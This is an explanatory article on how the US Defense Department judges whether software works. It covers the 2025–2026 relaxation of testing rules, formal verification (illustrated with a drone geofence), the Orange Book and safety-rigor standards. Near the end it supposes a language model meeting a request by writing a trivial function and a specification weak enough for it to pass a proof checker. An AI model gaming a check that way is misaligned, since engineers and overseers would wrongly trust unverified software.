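# Software assurance in the US Department of Defense and the loosening of its requirements for AI and other software

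## What counts as evidence that military software works

Software assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that software does what it should and resists attack. Before the US Department of Defense (DoD), which the Trump administration has rebranded the Department of War, buys or fields a program, it asks for evidence: test results, safety analyses, security reviews, records that support the price and, for a few products, mathematical proof. In 2025 and 2026, Congress and the department relaxed some of these requirements, mainly to get AI and other software to troops sooner.

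In October 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, published *The Department of Defense Wants Less Proof its Software Works*, which criticized the draft of the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy. EFF objected that the bill would let the department buy technology, especially AI, with less obligation to show that it was effective and worth the money.

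That headline uses "proof" in the everyday sense, not the mathematical one. EFF drew on *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* (2025), by Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, and Julia Gledhill, an analyst at the Stimson Center. They were worried about price data and testing. Under a 1962 law, contractors on larger contracts must hand over cost and pricing data and certify them as accurate, complete and current, which matters most when the department has no competing offer to compare. The Senate's version of the bill would have made testing more flexible and left more of it to industry. Only the testing concern bears on reliability, because price data can show that a program costs too much but not that it works.

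The government has required mathematical proof only for a small class of high-security products, so there was little requirement to loosen. *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), a report by a National Academies committee of outside experts, urged the department to "strongly incentivize" developers to use proof on their most critical components, but did not call for a mandate.

### One small function, checked several ways

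An example makes the kinds of evidence easier to tell apart. Suppose a drone may fly only within 10,000 metres of its base. One function in its software receives each requested destination as two whole numbers, x metres east of the base and y metres north, and passes a destination to the autopilot. Its *specification*, the precise statement of what it must do, is that for every x and y, the destination it passes on is within 10,000 metres of the base.

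An engineer writes the function in the obvious way, using Pythagoras's theorem. If x² + y² is at most 10,000², or 100,000,000, the point is inside the circle and the function passes the request on unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes the point (0, 0), and the drone goes home.

*Verification* is checking whether the engineer built the function to the specification. *Validation* is checking whether the specification was right for the job, such as whether a circle of that size around that base is what the commander needs. A product can pass either check and fail the other. The Army's augmented-reality headset for soldiers had a problem with validation. In 2018 the Army awarded Microsoft an agreement worth $22 billion to develop it. Four years later, as Toh and Gledhill recount, the department's inspector general found that officials had still not defined the minimum level of user acceptance that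 would show whether the headset met soldiers' needs, so they had no written standard to validate it against.

*Testing* means running the software on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. Say the engineer tries points due east of the base. The function accepts a request for 9,000 metres and sends the drone home for requests of 10,001, 20,000 and 50,000 metres. Every line of the function has run, and every result was correct.

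The function is still broken. The engineer stored the squares and their sum as unsigned 32-bit numbers, which go up to 4,294,967,295 and then start again from zero. The function works correctly at 65,535 metres, but the square of 65,536 is 4,294,967,296, one more than the maximum, so the computer stores it as 0. Because 0 is under the limit, the function sends the drone 65 kilometres out.

Software commonly fails this way. The National Academies committee cites empirical studies in which deployed programs often had defects in code that testers had run, but not in the exact way that would expose the defect. Testing every possible input is impractical too. Two 32-bit inputs make 2⁶⁴ possible pairs, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion tests a second, even for a function a few lines long. In real programs, the number of possible paths grows at least exponentially with the size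 of the code.

The engineer also cannot extrapolate from the tests already done. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will hold 30 because steel responds smoothly to load. Software does not respond smoothly to its inputs, so a correct answer at 65,535 does not show that the answer at 65,536 will be correct. A National Research Council panel made this argument in 2007 when it said that developers were using tests to support claims of reliability that tests could not justify, and the committee repeats it.

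Better testing narrows the gap. *Fuzzing* feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs. In this case, about one random pair in forty makes the arithmetic wrap round, so a few hundred tries would almost certainly expose the fault. Fuzzing would miss a fault that only a single pair triggers. Unlike the more mathematical methods, testing runs the real program, sometimes on the real aircraft with real users, so it can find problems that nobody thought to specify.

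*Static analysis* examines code without running it. The tool builds a model of everything the code might do and checks it for a given bad behavior. On the drone function, it would detect that x can be as large as two billion and that the square of such a number cannot fit in 32 bits, and raise an alarm. Static analysis covers all inputs at once, but no tool can settle such questions exactly for every program, so practical tools miss some faults and raise some false alarms. If another part of the software already discards every request beyond 30 kilometres, the overflow can never happen, but a tool that examines the function alone will still flag it. The committee concludes that running code is the best way to find bugs and static analysis is the better way to establish that there are none.

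*Formal verification* goes further and produces a mathematical proof, which a computer checks step by step, that the code meets its specification. For the drone function the proof splits into two cases:

- If the function sends the drone home, the destination is (0, 0), and 0 is less than 100,000,000.
- If it passes the request on, then the *stored* sum was at most 100,000,000. The engineer must now show that the stored sum equals the *true* sum.

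With 32-bit storage, the second case of the proof fails because the stored and true sums differ whenever the arithmetic wraps round. The engineer finds the fault through this failure. Storing the sum as an unsigned 64-bit number fixes the fault. The largest sum that two 32-bit coordinates can produce is 2⁶³, which fits, so the stored and true sums always agree and the proof holds for all 2⁶⁴ pairs.

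The proof is a much stronger result than any feasible number of tests could give, but it shows only that the function meets its specification, which can be incomplete or wrong. A function that ignores every request and always sends the drone home meets the specification, since it never commands a point outside the circle. The engineer therefore has to add a second clause requiring that requests inside the circle go through unchanged. If the planners drew the circle over a friendly airfield, the proof will still hold, and the function will let the drone fly over the airfield.

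The theorem concerns only the destinations that the function commands, but the drone's actual position also depends on wind, the autopilot, and a satellite signal that an enemy can jam or fake. The theorem assumes that the compiler translates the code faithfully and that the processor executes it correctly. The National Academies committee calls a poor model of the environment perhaps the most important weakness of formal methods. In its example, programmers can prove that they have implemented the RSA encryption algorithm correctly, but an attacker may still work out the secret key by measuring how long the computation takes.

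So a buyer needs more than one kind of evidence and a way to combine it. One proposal is the *assurance case*, a structured argument that a system has a stated property, with auditable evidence supporting each step. For the drone, it might combine a proof of the fence function, tests of the autopilot and flight trials under jamming. The committee thinks it is time to try this seriously, but concedes that theorists and practitioners still need to work out how to combine such different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

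### Who asks for the evidence

The *program office*, which manages the purchase for the department, wants to know whether the product meets its requirements on time and at the agreed cost. The *contractor* wants to know whether the product will satisfy the contract. The *safety reviewer* wants to know how much harm each function could do if it failed, and whether the developers checked it thoroughly enough for that level of harm. The *security authorizing official*, who grants the authority to operate (ATO), wants to know whether the department can accept the security risk of running the system on a military network. The *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (DOT&E), whose office reports to both the Secretary and Congress, wants to know whether ordinary troops can use the system effectively in realistic combat conditions. *Congress* wants to know whether public money bought something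 that works and, increasingly, why delivery took so long.

These questions overlap only partly. According to the National Academies committee, the ATO process concentrates on whether a system has security features such as access controls and whether its users follow good practices such as reviewing audit logs. A drone could pass all of these checks and still have the overflow in its geofence code. Static analysis might catch the overflow, but the committee found that each program office it heard from seemed to choose its own tools and decide which errors developers must fix.

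Sources of evidence also differ in how independent they are. The contractor knows the code best but has the most to gain from a favorable answer, and the program office wants its program to survive. DOT&E has less at stake in any one purchase, and Congress has given its tests some force. The U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* bars a major program from going beyond low-rate production until initial operational testing is complete. That rule covers only major programs, and much software is bought in smaller purchases.

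The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer has principal responsibility for AI across the department, including its principles for "responsible AI", which call for verification and for monitoring systems in use. The principles have little force. They come from a 2021 memo that is "not a department instruction", according to Alissa Czyz, who directed a review of them at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Of the 10 project officials GAO surveyed, three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their systems after deployment.

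This evidence matters more to the military than to a commercial buyer. Attackers probe commercial software over the internet every day, so its makers learn quickly where it is weak. The National Academies committee observes that military software may run for years before it faces an enemy. Until then, the department has to rely mostly on its own checks to know how the software will hold up.

There is a serious case for requiring less evidence, or at least for getting it faster. The Defense Innovation Board's *DIB SWAP Study Report*, which Congress commissioned, called speed and cycle time the most important metrics for managing software and argued that rules that delay deployment themselves expose the country to risk. The National Academies committee thinks speed and assurance both depend on sound design and on automated checks early in development, so it does not see a simple tradeoff between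 them.

The record of 2025 and 2026 is more mixed than EFF's headline suggests. The 2026 act, signed by President Trump on December 18, 2025, created an alternative test and evaluation pathway. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* describes it as a route for new warfighting capabilities. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, a defense-policy outlet, the act allows certain software programs to use such pathways but does not guarantee them access. *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists several provisions that lighten compliance requirements for "nontraditional" contractors, broadly those outside the department's usual cost-accounting regime.

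Other provisions work in the opposite direction. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *2026 NDAA* reports that the act gave DOT&E more authorities, although the department had already made large cuts to the office's staff. Congress also barred the Secretary from eliminating certain cyber red teams, which attack the department's own systems to find weaknesses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. In 2025, the department announced a Software Fast-Track initiative to change how it buys, authorizes and tests software. TechRadar's *Pentagon looks to shake up "outdated" software procurement* reports that the initiative also aims to give the department a clearer view of its software supply chain.

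The table leaves out proposals for fiscal 2027, which Congress was still negotiating in mid-November 2026.

| Kind of evidence | Who demands it | What happened in 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Certified cost and pricing data | Program office, under an act of Congress | Loosened, with lighter compliance for nontraditional contractors |
| Mathematical proof | Security evaluators, for a few products | Left alone |
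| Graded safety checks | Safety reviewer | Largely left alone |
| Security approval (ATO) | Security authorizing official | Loosening under way through Software Fast-Track, with more attention to supply chains |
| Developmental testing, to find and fix faults | Program office | Loosened for programs that get the alternative pathway |
| Operational testing, in realistic combat conditions | DOT&E and Congress | Mixed: a more flexible pathway and fewer staff, but more authorities for the director and protection for some red teams |

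## Mathematical proof of correctness: where it was required and what it costs

The geofence proof needed only two cases because the function contains no loops. Most programs contain loops, and the number of times a loop runs usually depends on the input, so an engineer cannot go through the cases one by one. In 1969 the British computer scientist Tony Hoare published a method for proving properties of such programs, building on a 1967 paper by Robert Floyd that did something similar for flowcharts.

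Hoare's method pairs a program, C, with two statements. The *precondition*, P, must be true before C starts, and the *postcondition*, Q, must be true once C has finished. Logicians write this as {P} C {Q}, which means that if P is true and C runs to the end, Q will be true.

Suppose the drone's software has to find the tallest obstacle on its route, so that the autopilot can fly above it. The heights are in a list of n entries, h[0] to h[n−1].

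```
highest = h[0]
i = 1
while i < n:
    if h[i] > highest:
        highest = h[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The precondition is that the list has at least one entry (n ≥ 1). The postcondition is that `highest` equals one of the entries and no entry exceeds it.

The trick is to find a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true every time the program arrives at the `while` line. Here the invariant is that i lies between 1 and n, and that `highest` is the greatest of the first i entries. The proof then takes four steps:

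- At the start, i is 1 and `highest` is h[0], which is certainly the greatest of the first one entry. The precondition guarantees that 1 is not more than n.
- On each pass, the program compares the next entry, h[i], with `highest` and keeps the larger. Now `highest` is the greatest of the first i + 1 entries. Then i goes up by one, and the invariant is true again.
- The loop stops when i is no longer less than n. Since the invariant keeps i from exceeding n, i must equal n, and `highest` is the greatest of all n entries.
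- The loop does stop, because i rises by one on every pass and n stays the same.

These steps cover a list of any length, which no amount of testing could. They also rule out two common faults. The program reads h[i] only when i is less than n, so it never reads past the end of the list. Because i never exceeds n, the counter cannot wrap round as the geofence's squares did.

The proof holds only if the precondition is met. If another part of the software passes in an empty list, the program will still read h[0] and treat whatever is in memory there as the height of an obstacle. So the engineer also has to prove that every caller supplies at least one entry. Proofs of large programs grow this way, function by function, because engineers must show that every call to a function meets its precondition.

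For real products, engineers use tools to do these proofs instead of working by hand. The engineer gives a tool the program and its specification, and the tool generates *verification conditions*, small logical statements that together imply that the program is correct (Urban and Miné, 2021, *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*). An automatic solver then tries to prove each one. Urban and Miné cite an aviation project in which the solver proved 95% of the conditions for individual functions and engineers had to help with the rest. The engineer's main work is supplying the loop invariants, which the solver often cannot find.

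### Carrying a proof down to the machine

A proof about source code does not by itself cover the machine code that a compiler produces from it and that the drone runs. Engineers can extend the proof to the machine code by *refinement*. They begin with a more abstract description of the task, such as "given some heights, return the greatest". The loop above is one way to do that, and working backward from the end of the list would be another. A program refines the description if it can do only what the description allows.

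If the machine code refines the source code, and the source code refines the description, then whatever engineers have proved about every behavior of the description is also true of the machine code. They can therefore do the hard reasoning on the description, which is small and simple.

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel that researchers unveiled in 2009. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system, which controls what memory and devices each program may use. According to the National Academies committee, the seL4 team linked an abstract model to the C code and the C code to the binary, and proved on the abstract model that the kernel protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. At its first release, seL4 had 10,000 lines of C and 200,000 lines of proof. The proofs now exceed a million lines. People wrote most of them by hand, and a computer program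 checked every step.

### Class A1 of the Orange Book

The US military was interested in this kind of evidence long before seL4. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) traces its concern with computer security to the 1960s, when many users began to share one machine. The Air Force's airlift command, for example, wanted a mainframe that could hold classified mission data while staff without clearances used it for ordinary work. According to *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015), a Defense Science Board task force reported in 1970 that existing technology could not do this safely. Two years later, an Air Force panel proposed that designers route every access to data through one mechanism, called a reference monitor, and keep it small enough to analyze completely.

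In August 1983 the department turned these ideas into a grading scheme, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. FAS's *The Rainbow Books* records that it became a formal department standard in December 1985 and that a directive called for its use throughout the department. The grades ran from D, for products with minimal protection, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1, "verified design".

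Class A1 required the same security features as B3, but vendors had to supply better evidence about them. This makes A1 an unusually clear example of a government requiring more assurance without more functionality.

The vendor first had to write a formal model of the security policy and prove it mathematically consistent. The usual starting point was a model by David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE, a nonprofit that advised the Air Force. In their model, a program may read data only at or below its own clearance and write data only at or above it, so Top Secret material cannot leak to a lower level. Bell and LaPadula treated security as an invariant of the whole computer, like a loop invariant, and proved that every permitted operation preserves it, so a system that starts secure stays secure.

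Next, the vendor had to provide a formal specification of what each function in the system's trusted core did. The vendor had to show that this specification matched the model, using formal techniques where tools existed and informal ones elsewhere. The vendor also had to use formal methods to search for covert channels, which are hidden routes that let a program with access to secrets signal to one without access, for instance by filling and emptying a shared disk. Informal techniques were enough for channels that work through timing.

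For the last step, from the specification to the code, the standard required only an informal demonstration. The vendor matched elements of one to elements of the other and argued that they corresponded. Even the highest grade did not require a proof about the program that would run. The required proofs would therefore not cover a fault like the geofence overflow, where the design is right but the arithmetic is wrong.

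Lipner, who reviewed the Orange Book before publication, recalls that the drafts contained a class above A1, called A2 or "verified implementation", which would have required proof down to the source code and a development team with security clearances. The published Orange Book replaced A2 with a speculative section on what might lie beyond A1, in which it acknowledged that verifying an operating system's source code had proven difficult.

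### Why buyers gave up on it

According to Lipner, vendors completed 76 Orange Book evaluations between 1984 and 1998. Only four were at A1, while 60 were at C2 or B1, grades that required no proof. By 1990, only two general-purpose operating systems had passed at any of the top three grades.

The main reason was that hardly anyone bought such systems. Digital Equipment, then a major computer maker, cancelled a high-security product in 1990 for lack of a market. IBM built a version of the Xenix operating system to the B2 standard and then gave it to a consulting company instead of continuing to sell it. Commercial customers did not want the military's controls on labeled data, although the Orange Book's designers had assumed that banks and other companies would, and that their demand would cover the cost.

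The controls did not suit the military especially well either. The Naval Research Laboratory tried out a message system based on the Bell–LaPadula model and found it almost unusable. To make such systems workable, designers had to exempt certain trusted programs from the rules. These exemptions undermined the theorem, even though its mathematics was sound.

Evaluation also caused delays, as evaluators began to insist on design documents even for the lower grades, where the Orange Book required little. Vendors hired staff to write documents that their own developers never used, and understandably lost patience. Lipner quotes an evaluator who in 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

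By then the department had lowered its expectations. A 1987 national policy, known by the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that handled national security information to use systems graded C2, a grade that did not involve proof. Vendors could still try for A1, but the policy did not make it compulsory.

In the late 1990s an international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced the Orange Book. The highest of its seven assurance levels, EAL7, required a formally verified design. In 2008 the US arm of the scheme, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), announced that it would continue to accept products that either met a US government profile or complied with EAL4. NIAP later stopped using the levels, in 2013 according to Black Box's *NIAP Certification vs EAL Certification for Security Testing*.

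NIAP now uses *protection profiles*, which list the security features that a type of product must have and the tests for them. Corsec's *NIAP's Targeted Assurance Protection Profiles* attributes the change partly to the cost and time of higher-level evaluations. Lipner reports that the US scheme also stated in 2014 that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost.

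This earlier change loosened the requirements for proof more than anything in 2025 or 2026 did. The motive was much the same as it is now. The government wanted commercial products, and the companies that made them would not wait for the evidence it required or pay for it.

The government gave up its requirement for proof largely without finding out whether proof was worth the cost. The strongest argument that it was right to do so is that evaluated products turned out to be no safer than others when independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software in the late 1990s. But almost all of those products held grades for which evaluators had checked features and read documents, not proofs. There were only four evaluations at A1, the grade that required proof, which were too few to show whether it was worthwhile.

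### The evidence that proof works

Better evidence came later, mostly from outside the department. The clearest is a test of CompCert, a C compiler that the French laboratory INRIA first released in 2005. Its developers proved that the machine code it produces behaves as the source code does. In 2011 researchers tested it with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, compiles each one with several compilers, runs the compiled versions and compares their output. If the outputs differ, at least one of the compilers has a bug.

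Csmith exposed hundreds of bugs in the mainstream compilers. In CompCert it found a handful, all in the unverified front end, which translates a program's text into the compiler's internal form. In about six years of processor time, the researchers found no wrong code produced by the verified parts. According to the National Academies committee, nobody has found a bug in those parts since.

The result is persuasive because the testers were not trying to confirm the proof. They ran the same tests on every compiler and found bugs only in code the proof did not cover. CompCert's guarantee applies only to source code free of undefined behavior, such as reading past the end of an array. Even a perfect compiler also preserves the programmer's mistakes, so CompCert would faithfully translate the drone's broken geofence, including the overflow.

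DARPA, the department's research agency, tried proof on aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS). The program used seL4 to build a quadcopter drone, which the committee says withstood a red team's attacks, and also worked on Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter. According to a magazine article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, the red team had six weeks with the aircraft and more access to its computer network than a real enemy could expect. Kathleen Fisher, the computer scientist who first managed HACMS, said afterwards that the attackers had failed to interfere with the aircraft at all.

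Fisher is not a neutral judge, and the failed attack shows only that one team did not find a way in within six weeks. The result does fit the theory, though. A microkernel is designed to keep programs apart, so attackers who take over one program still need a flaw in the kernel, or in the permissions its users have set, to reach the flight controls.

HACMS and CompCert do not show whether proof works for large programs. The best evidence is iFACTS, which predicts aircraft paths and warns UK air traffic controllers of conflicts. Altran UK launched it in 2011 after about five years' work. It has 250,000 lines of code, and the committee thinks it may be the largest formally proven system ever built. Altran proved that it would not crash with a runtime error or exceed its memory, and also proved properties of what it computes.

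The developers wrote iFACTS in SPARK, a restricted form of the Ada language that at the time had no true pointers and did not let programs claim more memory while running. Users therefore had to decide in advance, for example, the maximum number of aircraft the system would ever track. With these restrictions, the tools could prove more than 150,000 verification conditions automatically in about three hours. An earlier version of the same prover had needed hours or days for a single subprogram of SHOLIS, a 1990s system that helped naval crews operate helicopters at sea.

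The committee picked these successes to show what is possible, and such lists rarely include abandoned proofs. *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* (Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock, 2018) reports that controlled studies have suggested that formal methods find more errors, but that researchers dispute the designs of those studies.

Hoare later asked how software had become so reliable without proof. The likely answer is better programming languages, defensive programming, inspection and testing. These methods are probably good enough for most commercial software, but less so for weapons, which may go years without being used in combat.

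### What a proof leaves out

Proof is far easier on new code than on old. Engineers get furthest when they design software with proof in mind, but they wrote the hundreds of millions of lines of existing C and C++ mostly without doing so. Old code may also lack a specification. The National Academies committee warns that if no one can fully state what an old library does, engineers will end up with a proven replacement for only part of it, and users will run into the gaps.

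Sometimes a specification contains conflicting requirements that no program could satisfy. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, take an example from Singapore's driving handbooks. One advises drivers to leave a metre when they pass a parked vehicle, and another forbids them to cross a solid double white line. If someone has parked badly on a narrow road, a self-driving car cannot follow both. Writing the rules formally exposes the conflict before the car meets it, but people still have to decide which rule should give way.

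A vehicle can also fail even when each of its parts works correctly. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe one with a planner that sets the path, a safety system that brakes hard if the vehicle strays from the path near an obstacle, and a steering controller that limits how fast the wheels turn at low speed. On a tight turn beside a concrete barrier, the vehicle cannot steer sharply enough, so it strays toward the barrier and brakes. The lower speed tightens the steering limit further, and the vehicle can end up stuck in the middle of an intersection. The cause was a poor choice of parameters, which separate proofs about the three parts would not have revealed.

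Military systems have many such interactions between software and machinery. The committee decided that these interactions needed a separate study because analyzing them involves both the continuous mathematics of motion and the discrete mathematics of programs.

Timing is another gap. A proof about what a program computes does not cover how long it takes, and a flight controller that gives the right answer too late has failed. Engineers who write aviation software therefore use several tools, which a supplement to the aviation standard DO-178C allows them to count toward certification. Urban and Miné show how the tools cover one another's assumptions:

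- Proofs about individual functions assume that no arithmetic overflows and no pointer is invalid.
- A static analyzer called Astrée checks the whole program for such errors.
- That check also supplies the clean source code that CompCert needs for its guarantee.
- CompCert then carries everything that the engineers have established about the source down to the machine code.
- Separate analyzers work on the machine code and calculate the longest time and the most memory it could need.

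At the bottom of this chain the engineers still have to assume that the processor behaves as its manual describes.

### The social-process objection

In 1979 three computer scientists, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, objected to the idea of proving programs correct. As Gleirscher and colleagues summarize the argument, proof in mathematics is a social process in which mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading its proof, looking for holes in it and building on it. A computer-produced proof about a program is long and hard to read, so nobody will do this, and the three concluded that it was not a genuine proof.

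The objection was a good one at the time. A million lines of seL4 proof would be worthless if readers had to find the errors. The Dutch programming pioneer Edsger Dijkstra replied that people should write out the steps formally instead of relying on personal trust. Proof assistants such as Rocq, used for CompCert, and Isabelle, used for seL4, made that practical. They accept a proof only if a small core program can confirm every step. A skeptic still has to read the statement of the theorem and trust the core, which is small enough to study, but does not have to read the million lines of proof.

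De Millo, Lipton and Perlis still have a point about the theorem itself. A checker can confirm that the geofence meets its specification, but it cannot detect that the specified circle covers a friendly airfield. People have to catch that by reading the specification and arguing about it, which is the same social process the three described, applied to a much shorter text.

The philosopher James Fetzer doubted that reasoning about a model of a program can give any knowledge of how the real program will behave on a real machine. A proof that the binary correctly implements the model answers much of this objection, but only testing can address the part about the machine.

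### What proof costs now

The main burden of proving software correct is the time it takes from skilled people. Brookings' *Formal Methods as a Path Toward Better Cybersecurity* quotes the National Institute of Standards and Technology on the field's old reputation for taking far too long and needing a PhD. That reputation is still partly deserved. In most of the projects that the National Academies committee studied, the people doing the proofs had doctorates in the field or were working toward them. Proofs also need maintenance. Renaming a variable can break an automatic proof that worked the day before, which is a nuisance for a team that releases new software every week.

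Proof is easier to justify for software that many systems reuse. The CompCert team put enormous effort into proving its compiler correct, and an aircraft maker can compile its code with CompCert without repeating that work. The same is true of a kernel or an encryption library. Such components are fairly small, nearly every system needs one, and a flaw in one puts all the software that depends on it at risk. None of these reasons for proof applies to a program that a single unit will use for two years.

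Some companies have also found that proof saves time. In 2024 Amazon's cloud business replaced the software that checks whether each request may access a customer's data, which it does more than a billion times a second. The engineers proved that the new version met its specification, and it ran three times as fast as the old one. They chose proof mainly so they could change the software often without breaking it for existing customers.

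Advocates of proof used to argue that nothing else gave enough assurance, which managers could not weigh against the cost. At Amazon and Microsoft, advocates instead offered proof to teams that already spent heavily on reviewing and testing critical code, as a quicker way to reach the same confidence. If proof is also quicker for military software, the department's wish for speed is a reason to use more of it on critical components.

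The committee concluded in 2025 that formal methods had moved from research to practice. It considered encryption libraries, communication interfaces and the points where programs accept outside requests especially promising uses. It saw no sign of formal methods in the department's own systems, but acknowledged that classified programs might use them. Much of the technology behind the commercial successes had come from government research, including DARPA's.

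The committee wanted incentives for developers. It also wanted DARPA to pay for a group of "formal methods engineers" and send them to a few programs. The engineers would build the verified components themselves and fit them into the contractor's system. That would make up for the shortage of skills, at least for those programs.

DARPA has also been working on the shortage, and the U.S. Army's *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* lists several of its programs. PROVERS (Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems) aims to make formal methods usable by ordinary engineers. V-SPELLS is for modernizing large legacy systems, where proof is weakest, and CASE gives engineers tools to design and verify systems that can withstand cyberattack. These are research programs and don't require contractors to prove their software correct.

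AI could change the cost of proof more than any of them. Booz Allen's *The Math That Makes Technology Trustworthy* describes a method in which a language model writes a candidate proof and a formal tool checks it. This suits language models well, because the tool rejects a wrong proof and the model tries again, so a mistake wastes only time. An engineer can use a proof from an untrusted model because the tool has checked it, which is also why nobody needs to read the million lines of proof behind seL4.

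The committee recommended exploring AI for this work but did not estimate how much it would save. The seL4 figures suggest that if a model had written all 200,000 lines of the original proof, the team would have avoided most of the typing and much of the hard thinking. They would still have had to design a kernel simple enough to prove correct and decide what a secure kernel should do. Similarly, the prover became far faster between SHOLIS and iFACTS, but the iFACTS developers still had to decide how many aircraft the system should handle.

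The committee also suggests using AI to turn written requirements into formal specifications. That would address the larger remaining cost, but no checker can confirm that a specification captures what its author meant. If an engineer asks a model for both the specification and the proof of the geofence, the model could return the function that always sends the drone home, along with a specification weak enough for that function to meet, and the checker would accept the proof.

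## Safety standards that set how much checking each function gets

Most functions in a military system will never justify the cost of a proof, and many could fail without hurting anyone, so engineers need a rule for deciding how much checking each one gets. US military programs take this rule from MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard (2012), which covers hazards of every kind and has a short part on software. The standard binds a contractor only when the contract calls for it.

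For most hazards, engineers rate how bad the accident would be and how likely it is. They can estimate how often a valve will stick from records of similar valves. Software has no such record, because each program is different, and every copy of a program has the same faults and fails on the same inputs. According to the standard, estimating the failure probability of a software function is "difficult at best". Engineers therefore replace probability with the degree of control the software has over the hardware.

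### From a hazard to a level of rigor

The briefing *MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012) laid out the process in four steps. Engineers start with an identified hazard, work out how much control the software has over it, look up how much checking that combination requires, and review whether the contractor has done the checking.

The first step includes rating the hazard's severity. A hazard is *catastrophic* if it could kill or totally disable someone, do significant and irreversible environmental damage, or cost $10 million or more. It is *critical* if it could put three people in the hospital, cause a permanent partial disability, or cost at least $1 million. It is *marginal* if it could make someone miss a day of work, and *negligible* if its effects would be milder than that.

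In the second step, engineers put the software function into one of five control categories:

1. *Autonomous*: the software controls hazardous hardware, and nothing else can step in to prevent the accident.
2. *Semi-autonomous*: the software controls the hardware, but an independent safety mechanism has time to intervene. This category also includes displays that an operator must act on at once to prevent an accident.
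3. *Redundant fault tolerant*: the software issues a command, but someone or something else must complete it, and several independent safeguards protect against each hazardous condition.
4. *Influential*: the software gives operators information for their decisions, but they do not have to act on it to avoid an accident.
5. *No safety impact*.

Severity and control category together give the *software criticality index*, from 1 (most critical) to 5:

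| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the *level of rigor*, the minimum analysis and testing required for that function. At index 4 the program only has to run tests aimed at safety. At index 3 it must test in depth and analyze the requirements and the architecture. Index 2 adds analysis of the detailed design, and index 1 adds analysis of the code. At index 5 nothing more is required once safety engineers have confirmed that the function does not affect safety.

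### Releasing a weapon, with and without approval

Suppose the drone from the earlier example carries a small missile, and one function sends the command to release it. A release at the wrong moment or on the wrong target could kill someone, so the severity of this hazard is catastrophic whoever gives the order.

In the first version of the drone, the function sends the command, but the missile stays locked until an operator presses a separate switch. Independent safeguards also block a release over the base or before the drone has reached a safe height. An operator has to complete the command, so the function is in category 3 and its index is 2. The contractor must analyze the function's requirements, architecture and design, and test it in depth.

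In the second version, the engineers remove the switch and the software releases the missile by itself. The function is in category 2 if an operator is watching and has time to abort through an independent link, and in category 1 if nobody can intervene. Both categories give an index of 1, so the contractor now has to analyze the code too.

Without that extra step, engineers would have analyzed only the requirements, architecture and design, and would have missed the geofence's overflow. But the scale stops at 1, so the minimum work is the same for a drone that an operator can still abort and one that nobody can contact.

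Having a person in the loop does not automatically put a function in category 3. Suppose the operator's switch only sets a value called `approved`, which the release software reads. A fault in that software could release the missile without approval, so the switch is not an independent safeguard. If the operator has to spot a wrong target on the drone's own display and abort at once, the display software is itself in category 2, with an index of 1. Contractors have a reason to argue for category 3, because it spares them the code analysis, so reviewers need to check how the approval is implemented.

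A program can also field a function without finishing the required work if an official formally accepts the risk. If the tasks for index 1 are incomplete, the program must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The program manager then decides, in writing, whether to pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the risk. A representative of the users must agree before an official accepts a High or Serious risk.

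The standard leaves open what each task involves. "Analysis of code" could mean running a good static analyzer or asking a colleague to read the program. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), which covers borrowing methods from the car industry, criticizes the standard for barely defining specific measures for each level of risk. Engineers get more detail from handbooks, such as a guide by the armed services' software safety authorities, JS-SSA (2018), which includes tracing every safety requirement to the design.

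### DO-178C and the coverage of tests

Aircraft developers follow a much more detailed standard, DO-178C, published in 2011 by RTCA, a US nonprofit that writes aviation standards. Civil regulators accept it as a way to show that airborne software is fit to certify. The US armed services certify their own aircraft, and their airworthiness reviewers often use evidence produced under DO-178C.

DO-178C has five levels, based on what a failure would do to the aircraft and the people aboard. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, usually meaning the loss of the aircraft. Levels B, C and D cover hazardous, major and minor failures, and Level E covers software with no effect on safety. Developers must meet 71 objectives at Level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. People independent of the developers must check 30 of the objectives at Level A, compared with five at Level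 C. The levels suit flight controls better than weapons because the standard was written for civil aircraft, so a military program may need another standard as well.

Much of the work is tracing the links between requirements and code. Developers break the system's requirements into high-level software requirements, break those into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and then write the code. At Levels A to C, they must be able to trace these links in both directions, which lets them check that they have implemented every requirement and find code that no requirement explains.

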